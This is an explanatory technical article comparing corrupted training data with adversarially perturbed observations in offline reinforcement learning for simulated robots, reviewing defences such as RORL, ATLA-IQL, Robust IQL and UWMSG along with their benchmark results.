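# Corrupted training data and perturbed test-time observations in offline reinforcement learning: does a defence against one protect against the other?

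## What are the two threats, and how do they differ?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards how to act, usually by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns from a fixed dataset of past behaviour and has no contact with the environment until training is over. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) lists robotics, autonomous driving and healthcare as likely uses. In all three, experimenting is expensive or dangerous, but records of past behaviour may already exist.

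An offline reinforcement learning agent trains on a log of past interactions and, after deployment, uses sensor readings to choose an action at each time step. Both the log and the readings can be wrong. *Data corruption* means changes to the log before training. *Observation perturbation* means changes to the readings after deployment that leave the true state of the environment unaltered. Some papers use other terms. *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (2024) uses "poisoning" and "evasion", while Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, distinguish training-time from testing-time robustness.

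A faulty knee sensor can expose a two-legged walking robot to either threat. If the sensor misreads the knee angle while engineers record the training data, and a technician replaces it before deployment, the robot learns from wrong readings but acts on correct ones. If the sensor instead works during recording and fails a week after deployment, the training data are correct but the robot acts on wrong readings. The hardware fault is the same in both cases, but it is not obvious that a remedy for one helps in the other.

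### Learning from a log

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ, usually just below 1, that makes early rewards count more than late ones. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For the robot, a state is roughly a list of joint angles and velocities, an action is a set of motor torques, and the reward is mostly forward progress. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The goal is to learn a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … over an episode.

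The log consists of transitions (s, a, r, s′): the robot was in state s, applied torques a, received reward r and ended up in s′. From these, many offline methods estimate a Q-function. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. V(s) is the same quantity when the policy picks the first action as well. One equation ties them together:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

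Temporal-difference methods learn from their own estimates. For each transition, they move Q(s, a) towards the target r + γV(s′), where V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 3 and a next state worth 200, the target is 201. If a sensor fault in the log replaces s′ with a state worth 100, the target drops to 102, although the robot's action was no worse. The error enters the estimated value of s, and then the value of the state before s, because that state's target depends on V(s).

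No log covers every state and action, but a neural network will still produce a value for any pair, including those that are rare in the log or absent from it, which researchers call out-of-distribution. Some of these values will be too high by chance, and a policy that picks the action with the highest estimate will pick the overestimated ones. An agent with access to the environment would try the action, get a poor reward and correct itself, but Ayabe and colleagues point out that an offline agent cannot. Fu and colleagues mention earlier work in which strong algorithms trained only on an expert's trajectories can end up with diverging Q-values.

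Offline methods commonly keep the policy close to the actions in the log or apply pessimism, which means deliberately lowering value estimates where the data leave them uncertain. One way to measure this uncertainty is with a Q-ensemble, a set of Q-functions trained in parallel, whose disagreement tends to be large where data are scarce. Both threats interfere with these approaches. If the log is corrupted, keeping the policy close to it also keeps the policy close to the corruption. A perturbed observation may be a state that the log never contained, for which the value estimates were already unreliable.

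Most experiments on both threats use D4RL, the benchmark of Fu and colleagues, and mainly its simulated walking and hopping robots Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Each robot comes with several logged datasets and a simulator for testing. Results are reported as a normalised score, 100 × (return − random policy's return) / (expert's return − random policy's return), so a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the HalfCheetah reference returns as −280.18 for the random policy and 12,135 for the expert.

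### Data corruption

The usual test of data corruption comes from Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, the paper that introduced the Robust IQL method. It has two settings. The corruption rate c is the share of transitions that the experimenter alters, and the corruption scale η is the size of the change. (Papers often write ε for the scale; ε has another job below.) For random corruption of states, the experimenter picks c·N of the N transitions and replaces each chosen state with

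ŝ = s + λ · std(s), where each coordinate of λ is uniform between −η and η.

Here std(s) is the standard deviation of each coordinate over the whole dataset. If the knee angle has a standard deviation of 17 degrees and η is 1, the logged angle changes by up to 17 degrees in either direction. Actions and next states are corrupted in the same way. The corruption of rewards is much more severe, because a random number between −30η and 30η replaces the original. Yang, Zhong and colleagues chose the factor of 30 because small random changes to rewards have little effect on offline methods.

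The harm depends on which element is corrupted. A wrong state pairs a sensible action with a situation where it may not make sense. A wrong action trains the policy to output torques that were never applied. Wrong rewards and wrong next states both distort the value target, as in the example where the target fell from 201 to 102.

There is also an adversarial version, in which the experimenter first trains a separate agent on the clean data. The experimenter then uses 100 steps of gradient descent to search the allowed box for the altered state in which that agent's Q-function gives the logged action the lowest value. The experimenter alters actions and next states the same way, but multiplies rewards by −η, which flips their sign when η = 1.

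The main experiments set c = 0.3 and η = 1 and use the "medium-replay" datasets, which contain every transition an agent recorded while training to a medium level of performance. For Walker2d that is about 302,000 transitions, of which about 90,000 are corrupted. After training, Yang, Zhong and colleagues test every agent in an environment without corruption. Later work follows the same procedure, sometimes with less corruption. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025), for example, uses a rate of 0.2 and a range of 0.3 for offline training on AntMaze, a maze task that gives a reward only at the goal.

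A 30% corruption rate can mean different things in different papers. Yang, Zhong and colleagues treat the four entries of a transition as independent, so the robot's posture at step 8 can be wrong as the next state of one transition and right as the state of the following one. A real sensor fault would corrupt both. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the Robust Decision Transformer, stores whole trajectories instead, so one bad reading affects both transitions. If 30% of readings are bad and the errors are independent, about 51% of transitions (1 − 0.7²) contain at least one bad reading. The same nominal rate therefore means heavier corruption in this paper than in the first.

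In their theoretical work, *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) instead give the attacker a budget of r changes, each of which may add, delete or alter an item by any amount. They count single transitions if the tampering happens after the data are complete. If it happens during collection, they count whole trajectories, because a false reading can make the recording controller act differently and so change the rest of the trajectory.

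*Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a setting for deliberate corruption in which anyone can contribute experience to an open dataset and developers train on it to save money. The attacker is a contributor or someone who processes the data, and has a reason to keep both the rate and the size of the changes low because large changes are easier to detect. By comparison, changing 30% of the data by a full standard deviation looks more like a stress test than a stealthy attack.

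### Observation perturbation

For deployed agents the standard definition is the state-adversarial Markov decision process of Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. It adds one component to the ordinary model, an adversary ν that maps each true state s to a false one, ŝ = ν(s). At every step the policy receives ŝ and picks an action from π(a | ŝ). The environment then moves on from the true s, using P(s′ | s, a), and pays the reward for what really happened. For a fixed policy and a fixed adversary, the value of a state is

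V(s) = Σₐ π(a | ν(s)) · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [r + γV(s′)].

The adversary appears in this formula once, inside the policy. It has no other way to do harm.

The perturbed observation ŝ must also stay within a set B(s) of states near the true state s, because the problem would be trivial if the adversary could show the agent anything. In most experiments, B(s) contains every ŝ whose coordinates each differ from those of s by at most ε, the perturbation radius. Researchers usually normalise the observations first, so that one unit is one standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues set ε to 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.075 for Hopper. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) still uses the same kind of set.

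Zhang and colleagues use "adversary" for the worst case of ordinary measurement error. In their example, a car with an inaccurate GPS position plans a route that would be safe from that position, but hits a wall. The definition also covers deliberate attacks. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) describes an attacker who adds imperceptible noise to a robot arm's camera image while the object on the table stays put. Motor faults fall outside the definition because they change what the robot does, and so change the true state directly.

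A policy that performs well with true observations can still fail under perturbation, and the worst case can be far worse than the average one. Zhang and colleagues trained a Hopper agent with a standard online method and no defence. Its return was about 3,168 with true observations, 2,915 with random noise throughout the ball of radius 0.075, and 734 under their strongest attack with the same radius. They also construct a toy problem with three states in which the best ordinary policy earns nothing once an adversary swaps the observed states, while a policy that acts at random is unaffected and earns something.

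Offline agents have the same weakness. In *RORL*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022) demonstrate it with conservative Q-learning, a well-known pessimistic method, on a Walker2d dataset. Performance falls markedly when they shift each normalised observation by up to 0.15 per coordinate, in whichever direction most changes the agent's choice of action. They attribute the fall to a Q-function that changes abruptly between neighbouring states. Their remedy is smoothing, which means training the policy and value function to change little when the input changes little.

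### Side by side

| | Data corruption | Observation perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | States, actions, rewards or next states in the log | Only the observation that enters the policy |
| When | Once, before training | At every step of deployment |
| Typical budget | 30% of transitions, up to 1 standard deviation per coordinate | Every observation, at most 0.05 to 0.15 standard deviations per coordinate |
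| Attacker's knowledge in typical tests | Clean data and a separately trained agent | Often the victim's own policy |
| After the fault ends | The policy stays wrong until someone retrains it | The policy is intact |

The two budgets differ less in total than in how the error is distributed. Under the standard random test, an altered coordinate moves by half a standard deviation on average. The test leaves 70% of states untouched, so the average shift over the whole dataset is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 standard deviations, which happens to equal the largest perturbation radius in the opening example of Yang, Bai and colleagues. Corruption leaves most states exactly right and some badly wrong, so a learning method may be able to find the bad ones and discount them. Perturbation may alter every observation, but only slightly, so there is nothing to discard, and a policy whose actions change little when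 its input changes slightly has a good chance of working. Squared error gives large errors more weight, and by that measure the corrupted dataset is over four times worse than the perturbed observations (0.1 against 0.0225).

The two threats also overlap little in what they change. Data corruption can alter the logged states, actions, rewards and next states, but only the logged state has a direct counterpart among the deployed robot's inputs. Nakanishi and colleagues note that researchers usually treat reward poisoning as a training-time problem, because a trained policy does not use the reward function when it acts.

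The deployment-time attacker usually knows more about the victim. Yang, Bai and colleagues compute their perturbations from the victim's own policy, and the attacker can respond to each state as it comes up. Someone who tampers with training data must do so before the victim is trained, and can at best train a substitute policy to predict what the victim will learn. Some deployment-time attacks, however, need less knowledge of the victim. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, requires only that the attacker can read or infer the agent's observation channel, and reports that attacks built against one algorithm often work against others. Xu and colleagues also use a substitute in their deployment-time attack, which picks, out of 50 random candidates, the observation that most changes the action of a separately trained policy.

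For anyone running a robot, the clearest difference between the two threats is how long the damage lasts. Training on a corrupted log puts errors into the network's weights, and they remain there even if the deployed robot's sensors are perfect. Perturbing observations at test time leaves the weights unchanged. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (2024) goes further and claims that noise at one time step has no direct effect on later decisions. This is true of a policy that acts only on the current observation, although a robot that stumbles because of one false reading may already have fallen when the next, correct one arrives. The claim does not hold for the Decision Transformer, a sequence model that Xu and colleagues build on. Their version takes the last 20 steps as input, so one false reading stays in its input for 20 decisions.

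Most research on the two threats studies one in the absence of the other. Robust IQL's main tests use a clean environment. Work on perturbed observations usually assumes clean training data, and some defences depend on it. For example, the defence in *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* learns the statistics of true states during training and uses them to clean up observations later. Good results in these tests therefore leave open whether a defence against perturbed observations, such as RORL, also resists corrupted data, and whether a defence against corrupted data, such as Robust IQL, still works when a deployed robot's knee sensor gives false readings.

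## How does smoothing protect a policy from perturbed observations?

If a policy gives almost the same torques for every reading close to the true one, an attacker who can shift the reading only slightly can barely change the torques. Ordinary offline training does not reliably produce such a policy, as Yang, Bai and colleagues found when they attacked conservative Q-learning (CQL).

The CQL agent in that test had learned from the Walker2d "medium" dataset, which a single half-trained policy had generated. Yang, Bai and colleagues trained a second CQL agent with a smoothing loss and attacked both at 100 radii between 0 and 0.15. The attacks degraded the smoothed agent's performance much less, especially at larger radii.

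To find the cause, researchers perturbed 2,560 logged states and examined each agent's Q-values for them. Plain CQL's estimates moved further from the original values as ε grew from 0.05 to 0.14. The smoothed agent's estimates changed more gradually from one state to the next.

### Why an uneven Q-function makes an unstable policy

The Q-function affects the deployed robot only through the policy, which training shifted towards whichever action had the highest estimated value in each state. Suppose the Q-function gives 200 to pushing off with the left leg in state s and 198 to pushing off with the right. In a neighbouring state, 0.1 standard deviations away, it gives 197 and 201. A policy that follows these estimates pushes off with the left leg in the first state and the right leg in the second. If the robot is in the first state but a faulty sensor reports the second, it uses the wrong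 leg.

The true values of two such similar postures are usually close, so the switch is probably an estimation error. Offline training has little data to correct this error. Temporal-difference learning fits the Q-function at the logged states, and the neural network interpolates the values between them. The agent cannot visit those intermediate states to check the estimates.

### RORL's training losses

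RORL starts from SAC-10, an offline version of the soft actor-critic algorithm with an ensemble of ten Q-functions. All ten learn from the same value target:

r + γ · [minⱼ Qⱼ(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′)], with a′ drawn from the policy at s′.

Taking the lowest of the ten estimates is a form of pessimism, and the α term rewards the policy for keeping some randomness. RORL adds a smoothing loss on the Q-functions, a penalty on unfamiliar states and actions, and a smoothing loss on the policy.

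Both smoothing losses begin with a search for the worst neighbour ŝ of a logged state s. RORL draws 10 or 20 random states from the box of radius ε around s and keeps the one with the largest loss. This search is crude, since a Walker2d state has 17 coordinates and 20 random points will seldom land near the worst of the box's 131,072 corners. Yang, Bai and colleagues also tried a gradient search on half of the training steps. It raised the time per thousand steps from 29.6 to 72.7 seconds, and the agents were about as robust as those trained with random sampling alone. They suggest that three million training steps make up for the cruder search. Even with a single random neighbour per state, RORL beat SAC-10 by a wide margin.

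For the Q-functions, the loss compares the value of the logged action a in the two states. With δ = Q(ŝ, a) − Q(s, a), it is

(1 − τ) · δ² if δ is positive, and τ · δ² if δ is negative.

RORL sets τ to 0.2. If the value rises by 2 from s to ŝ, the loss is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. If it falls by 2, the loss is only 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, and it would have to fall by 4 to produce the same loss as a rise of 2. RORL penalises rises more because, in the offline setting, an overestimate can lead the policy to choose an untried action, while an underestimate mostly makes the policy cautious.

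On Walker2d with true observations, setting τ to 0 gave poor results, and setting it to 0.5 or 1 did worse than leaving out this loss altogether. Yang, Bai and colleagues attribute the poor results at τ = 0 to overestimated values for the logged states themselves. This explanation fits the formula, because at τ = 0 the loss penalises only rises in Q from s to ŝ, and training can remove a rise by increasing Q(s, a) as well as by lowering Q(ŝ, a).

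The policy has its own smoothing loss, which uses the Jeffreys divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

D(P, Q) = ½ · [KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P)].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on the order of the two distributions. Averaging the two directions removes that dependence. If the policy draws a torque from a bell curve with standard deviation 0.1, and a false reading moves the centre of the curve by 0.1, the divergence is 0.5. If the centre moves by 0.3, the divergence is 4.5, so large changes of action are penalised far more than small ones. RORL finds the neighbour ŝ with the largest divergence, multiplies that divergence by a weight and adds it to the ordinary policy loss, which favours actions with high values.

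### Overestimation at the edge of the data

Smoothing relies on neighbouring states having similar values, which can fail at the edge of the logged data. Suppose the robot in the log sometimes leaned forward 20 degrees and recovered, and that this posture has a value of 200. It never leaned further, and just past 20 degrees it would fall, so the true value there is 40. The log has no transitions from the steeper lean to bring its estimated value down to 40, and the smoothing loss raises the estimate towards 200. The low setting of τ weakens this effect without removing it. A policy that learns from such values may treat a dangerous posture as a good one.

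RORL addresses this by penalising unfamiliar states and actions. It takes perturbed states ŝ from the box around s, and the current policy chooses an action â in each. The standard deviation of the ten estimates of Q(ŝ, â), written u, measures how much the Q-functions disagree. Each Q-function's new target is its own current estimate minus λu. If u is 15 and λ is 1, every target is 15 below the current estimate. The next update repeats the subtraction with the new estimates, so the values keep falling as long as the functions disagree. The functions mostly agree near the logged data, so the penalty has little effect there.

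RORL smooths the value of the logged action and penalises the actions that the policy picks. It smooths the logged action's value because the policy should act much as in the logged data when it is close to that data. An earlier method, pessimistic bootstrapping (PBRL), also penalised the policy's actions, but only in logged states. RORL extends the penalty to the surrounding states, which an attacker can make the robot see. In the Walker2d attack experiments, λ shrinks from 1 to 0.1 during training, since a strong penalty throughout could drive all the values below zero.

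### Results with true observations

On the standard benchmark, smoothing did not reduce performance when the sensors worked, even though it stops a policy from reacting sharply where a sharp reaction is right. Yang, Bai and colleagues trained RORL with very small radii, between 0.001 and 0.01, on 15 datasets from HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. Its average normalised score was 85.7, against 70.2 for CQL and 74.4 for PBRL. EDAC, which trains its Q-functions to have different gradients, came closest with 82.9. It used 10 to 50 Q-functions, depending on the task, and scored only 71.2 when limited to ten, the number RORL uses. RORL probably scored higher because even an undisturbed robot keeps reaching states slightly different from the logged ones.

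The advantage does not extend to every task. On simulated robotic hand tasks, RORL ranked in the top two of eight methods on six of twelve datasets. On one of the large AntMaze datasets, it scored 16.3, while implicit Q-learning (IQL), a method that never estimates the value of actions outside the log, scored 39.6.

### Results under attack

For the attack experiments, Yang, Bai and colleagues retrained RORL with larger radii. On Walker2d, the radii were 0.07 for the policy and 0.03 for the Q-functions and the penalty. They then perturbed every observation by up to 0.3, more than four times the largest training radius.

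The experiments used three kinds of perturbation. With random noise, the false reading is drawn at random from the box. In the action-difference attack, the attacker picks the reading that most changes the policy's action, much as in the CQL test. In the lowest-value attack, the attacker picks the reading ŝ that minimises Q(s, π(ŝ)), so the robot takes the lowest-value action for its true state s that a false reading can induce. For the last two, the attacker either chooses the best of 50 random candidates or takes 10 gradient steps from each of 20 starting points. The attacker knows the victim's policy and, for the lowest-value attack, its Q-functions.

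The table gives the normalised score averaged over radii from 0 to 0.3, with RORL first and EDAC second. Both used ten Q-functions and learned from the "medium" datasets.

| Attack | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 58.6 / 59.2 | 94.1 / 95.1 | 84.8 / 72.2 |
| Action difference, 50 candidates | 49.5 / 44.5 | 91.0 / 68.3 | 78.4 / 69.7 |
| Action difference, gradient | 38.0 / 33.0 | 56.9 / 37.2 | 53.9 / 45.5 |
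| Lowest value, 50 candidates | 43.5 / 38.1 | 71.0 / 62.1 | 51.5 / 38.3 |
| Lowest value, gradient | 28.2 / 25.0 | 43.3 / 35.9 | 34.7 / 23.7 |
| Average | 43.6 / 40.0 | 71.2 / 59.7 | 60.7 / 49.9 |

Walker2d gives the clearest evidence that smoothing protects a policy. The two methods score about the same there under random noise, so RORL's lead of more than 20 points under the first action-difference attack cannot come from a better walking policy. On Hopper, RORL already leads by 12.6 points under random noise and leads by 8 to 13 points under the four attacks, so much of its lead under attack may come from a better agent overall. On HalfCheetah, the benefit is small.

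RORL's lead extends beyond the attack it trains against. Its policy loss uses the same measure as the action-difference attack, which could have made it effective only against that attack. Its lead on Walker2d is largest under that attack, but on Hopper its lead is larger under the lowest-value attack, which it never trained against.

SAC-10, the method RORL extends, averaged 41.1 on HalfCheetah, 31.2 on Walker2d and 0.95 on Hopper. The Hopper score doesn't measure robustness, because SAC-10 had not learned the task and scored 0.8 even with true observations.

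Smoothing protects a policy less as the attack grows. When Yang, Bai and colleagues gave the larger radii more weight in the average, RORL's score under the gradient version of the lowest-value attack fell to 17.7 on HalfCheetah, 26.7 on Walker2d and 21.1 on Hopper. EDAC scored lower on all three, at 14.4, 18.8 and 9.6.

Smoothing also helps the attacker, because a smooth Q-function has more informative gradients. An attacker using RORL's Q-functions finds better directions in which to perturb observations than one using EDAC's. When Yang, Bai and colleagues tested this by swapping the Q-functions used to attack the two policies, RORL's lead over EDAC under the lowest-value attack widened from 37.3 to 51.2 points at the largest radius on Walker2d. Attacking each policy with its own Q-functions therefore understates RORL's advantage.

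### Which part of RORL does the protecting?

Yang, Bai and colleagues removed RORL's components one at a time on Walker2d. The attack columns below use the versions with 50 candidates, and the average covers all five tests.

| Version | Random noise | Action difference | Lowest value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RORL | 94.1 | 90.9 | 71.0 | 71.2 |
| No penalty on unfamiliar states and actions | 68.4 | 62.0 | 35.9 | 45.2 |
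| Penalty in logged states only | 74.1 | 70.5 | 46.3 | 52.4 |
| No policy smoothing | 92.8 | 78.7 | 67.1 | 65.3 |
| No Q-function smoothing | 92.7 | 91.1 | 62.2 | 68.7 |

The penalty matters most, although it is not a smoothing technique. Without it, RORL averages only 45.2 even with both smoothing losses, well below the 59.7 of EDAC, which does no smoothing. Part of this drop is in general competence, since the version without the penalty scores only 68.4 under random noise, which barely affects the full method. RORL does not use the penalty on HalfCheetah, because the minimum over ten Q-functions is pessimistic enough there.

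The effect of policy smoothing depends more on the type of perturbation. Removing it lowers the score by about one point under random noise and by 12 points under the action-difference attack, as expected, since its loss limits how much the action changes. Removing Q-function smoothing makes no difference under the action-difference attack but lowers the score by 9 points under the lowest-value attack. Yang, Bai and colleagues advise users with limited computing time to drop Q-function smoothing first, because it contributes least and is the slowest part to run.

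Ensemble size also affects robustness. On Walker2d, versions with 6, 8 and 10 Q-functions start out about equal, but the version with 10 does considerably better as the attack gets stronger. More Q-functions give a more reliable measure of disagreement, which the penalty depends on.

Adding smoothing to other offline methods gave mixed results. It helped CQL, as the opening test showed. It improved IQL slightly on Walker2d and Hopper and hardly at all on HalfCheetah. It helped EDAC a little on Walker2d at radii between 0.2 and 0.3 but lowered its performance under attack overall. A related technique, S4RL, trains on perturbed copies of the logged states without an explicit smoothing loss. It made PBRL slightly more robust on Walker2d and hardly changed it on HalfCheetah. The benefit of smoothing therefore depends heavily on the method it is added to, and in these tests smoothing worked best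 alongside a penalty that covers the perturbed states.

### Earlier smoothing methods and learned adversaries

RORL's smoothing losses come from online reinforcement learning. In 2020, Zhang, Chen and colleagues defined the state-adversarial Markov decision process and proposed a regulariser, an extra training loss that penalises the policy for changing its action distribution within the box around a state. They justified it with a bound that ties the loss of return under attack to the size of that change. In the same year, Shen and colleagues published SR²L, which smooths both the policy and the Q-function. Its Q-function loss is the squared difference (Q(s, a) − Q(ŝ, a))² at the worst neighbour, so it penalises a rise and a fall equally. RORL uses both ideas and adds the asymmetry and the penalty, which an online agent needs less because it can try a doubtful action and observe the result.

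Nakanishi and colleagues illustrate a limit of smoothing with an agent that must cross a valley by either a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wide one. The narrow bridge is better in clear weather, but in fog a small position error on it is fatal, so the agent should take the wide one. Smoothing keeps the agent's steps steady on whichever bridge it has chosen. To prefer the wide bridge, the agent must account for how much return it would lose over the whole crossing if its readings were wrong.

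Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) in 2021. It trains the policy, called the victim, against an adversary that is itself a reinforcement learning agent. The adversary sees the true state, outputs a false reading within the allowed box, and receives the negative of the victim's reward. Training alternates between teaching the adversary to exploit the current victim and teaching the victim to cope with the current adversary. Because the adversary maximises long-term damage, the victim can learn to avoid situations where a false reading would be harmful. Nakanishi and colleagues point out that the alternation roughly doubles interaction with the environment. A variant, ATLA-SA, combines the learned adversary with the 2020 regulariser and gives the policy a memory of the last 100 steps, from which it can infer that a disturbance is persistent.

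Offline training provides no environment in which to train an adversary, so the offline adaptation ATLA-IQL uses the learned Q-function instead. Its adversary follows the gradient to find perturbed observations, within a radius of 0.025, that make the policy choose an action with a low estimated value. The policy then trains on those observations. Unlike plain smoothing, this method accounts for long-term return, but only as accurately as the Q-function estimates it. Because those estimates come from unperturbed data, they measure the damage from a single perturbed observation rather than from perturbations throughout an episode.

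### How well do these results hold up?

RORL remains a standard reference for defending against perturbed observations. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) lists it as an offline defence against perturbed states, and notes that perturbed actions, such as those caused by a failing motor, have received much less attention.

In the broadest retest, *RobustRLlib* (October 2026), Chen, Hu and colleagues put 17 robust methods and 6 standard ones into one software library and ran them under 273 kinds of disturbance. The methods include RORL and ATLA-IQL. Chen and colleagues call RORL the strongest offline robust algorithm they tested, and chose it to represent the offline methods in tests that combine several disturbances.

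Chen and colleagues retested 16 methods under one source of disturbance at a time, but they perturbed observations only on Hopper, using three kinds of random noise and two attacks. The attacks use gradients to search within a radius of 0.02 or 0.05 for the observation that most changes the policy's action. Under both observation perturbations and the other disturbances, most robust offline methods scored close to the standard algorithms they derive from, while robust online methods often scored much higher than theirs. Chen and colleagues suggest that a fixed dataset covers few of the disturbed situations, and that the conservative updates offline methods need may limit how robust they can become.

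The version of RORL in this retest also differs from the one in the 2022 attack experiments. On Hopper, Chen and colleagues smoothed the policy with a radius of 0.005, the setting that Yang, Bai and colleagues had used for tests with true observations. One of the random disturbances has a standard deviation 20 times that radius. Chen and colleagues also added a term that keeps the policy close to the logged actions, and trained RORL for three million updates on the walking and hopping robots, compared with one million for ATLA-IQL. The retest is therefore better evidence of RORL's general standing than of how much protection smoothing can give at a well-chosen radius.

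RORL lost more than half of its undisturbed score in two tests with several disturbances at once, and so did ATLA-SA, the strongest online method. The first test, on a robot arm that pushes an object, combined sensor noise of an eighth of a standard deviation with a displaced goal and changes in mass, damping, motor strength and control timing. The second, on Hopper, combined altered physics, noisy motors and delayed actions. When Chen and colleagues applied each source of disturbance to these two methods separately, including the sensor noise on the arm, changes in the physics lowered scores the most.

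Chen and colleagues also found that the disturbance a method was designed for does not reliably predict which disturbances it handles well. Among online methods, ATLA-SA performed best under perturbed observations, its intended target, but also under perturbed actions. An online method that randomises the simulator's physics during training performed best under changed physics and also under delays. Among offline methods, the best performer varied from one disturbance to the next.

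ATLA-IQL is an example of such a side benefit. Its training perturbed only observations, but it also scored 3.8 points more than plain IQL (95% interval 0.8 to 6.4) in the main offline tests, which changed gravity, body shape, motor strength, friction and similar factors but never the observations.

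## How do methods for corrupted data work?

Defences against data corruption assume that part of the log is wrong and that nobody knows which part, whereas RORL and the other smoothing methods treat the log as correct. These defences change the loss used to fit the value estimates, the weight of each sample, the log itself, or the network's internal representation of its inputs. Some change several of these.

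### Why imitation helps

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy the logged actions and does not estimate values. Yang, Zhong and colleagues found that random corruption of 30% of the transitions lowered its score by only 0.4% on average. Its score was already low without corruption, because it copies good and bad actions alike.

IQL, the method that Robust IQL extends, adds value estimates to imitation. It moves Q(s, a) towards the usual target r + γV(s′). It fits V(s) to Q(s, a) with a lopsided squared error, similar to the one in RORL, that puts a weight of 0.7 on cases where Q is above V and 0.3 on the rest. V(s) therefore settles somewhat above the value of the average logged action. The policy then maximises

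exp(β · [Q(s, a) − V(s)]) · log π(a | s), with β = 3,

over the logged states and actions. It still copies the log, but copies the better actions harder. An action worth 0.5 more than V(s) gets about 20 times the weight of one worth 0.5 less.

Yang, Zhong and colleagues traced IQL's resistance to corruption to this imitation step and proved a bound on the damage. In their experiment, they corrupted all four elements of the Hopper and Walker2d logs at a rate of 0.1 and changed one part of IQL at a time. Without the lopsided loss, the agent did somewhat worse. When they instead trained the policy to choose the action with the highest Q-value, the score fell almost to zero, well below behaviour cloning. A wrong value estimate can make an imitating policy copy a logged action too much or too little, but it cannot make the policy choose actions far from those in the log.

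### Limiting the effect of a bad value target

Plain IQL still fails when the next states are wrong. Yang, Zhong and colleagues plotted the value targets for Hopper and found that random rewards hardly changed their distribution. Wrong next states gave the distribution heavy tails, meaning that many more targets lay far from the centre than in a bell curve. Heavier tails generally went with lower scores.

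Robust IQL therefore replaces the squared error on the Q-function with the Huber loss, a standard tool of robust statistics. With x = r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a), the loss is

x² / (2κ) if |x| ≤ κ, and |x| − κ/2 if |x| > κ.

When the error is larger than κ, the loss grows only linearly, so its gradient with respect to Q(s, a) is no larger for a very bad target than for a moderately bad one. In the earlier example, a wrong next state moved the target from 201 to 102. If Q(s, a) is already 201, the error is −99. Under squared error, this transition's gradient is 99 times as large as that of a transition with an error of 1, whereas under the Huber loss with κ = 1, the two gradients are the same size.

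The other change is to the Q-ensemble. IQL normally trains two Q-functions and uses the lower estimate. This helps when states, actions or rewards are wrong, because the two estimates tend to differ on corrupted transitions, and using the lower one reduces the weight of those transitions in the policy loss. Taking the minimum is harmful when next states are wrong, because it repeatedly selects the lowest of several erratic estimates. The next targets are built on that estimate, so the values diverge towards large negative numbers.

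Robust IQL trains three or five Q-functions and takes a low quantile of their estimates instead of the minimum. If five functions estimate 150, 180, 190, 195 and 200, the minimum is 150 and the 0.25 quantile is 180. The quantile still penalises disagreement, but a single very low estimate no longer sets the value. Yang, Zhong and colleagues found that the penalty was larger for corrupted transitions than for clean ones. Robust IQL penalises disagreement on transitions in the log, whereas RORL penalises it on states and actions outside the log.

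When Yang, Zhong and colleagues removed Robust IQL's components one at a time, with all four elements corrupted, removing the Huber loss hurt performance most. The Huber loss may also lead the policy to give extreme actions more probability. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* reports that Robust IQL's policy has heavier tails than plain IQL's on corrupted Hopper data. This does little harm in the standard test, where the agent always takes its most probable action, but it matters more if the agent goes on to explore.

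### Giving suspect samples less weight

The Huber loss limits a transition's influence according to the size of its error. Uncertainty weighting instead looks at how well the rest of the data pin down the value at that point. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, introduced it to offline learning with a method called UWMSG, which minimises

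[r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)]² / σ², where σ² = max(1, standard deviation of the ten Q-functions at (s, a)).

If the ten estimates have a standard deviation of 15, the transition counts one fifteenth as much as one on which they nearly agree. This weighting is meant to reduce the effect of isolated false rewards, which can set the local value by themselves. When a false reward occurs among many similar, correct transitions, those transitions should outweigh it and limit the damage. UWMSG also discounts rare but correct transitions, because the weight does not separate them from isolated errors.

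Ye and colleagues tested UWMSG on three robots with corrupted rewards or next states. Its average return was 2,213, compared with 1,084 for MSG, the same method with equal weights. But both methods choose actions for their estimated value instead of learning a policy by imitation, and the modified IQL failed because it did the same.

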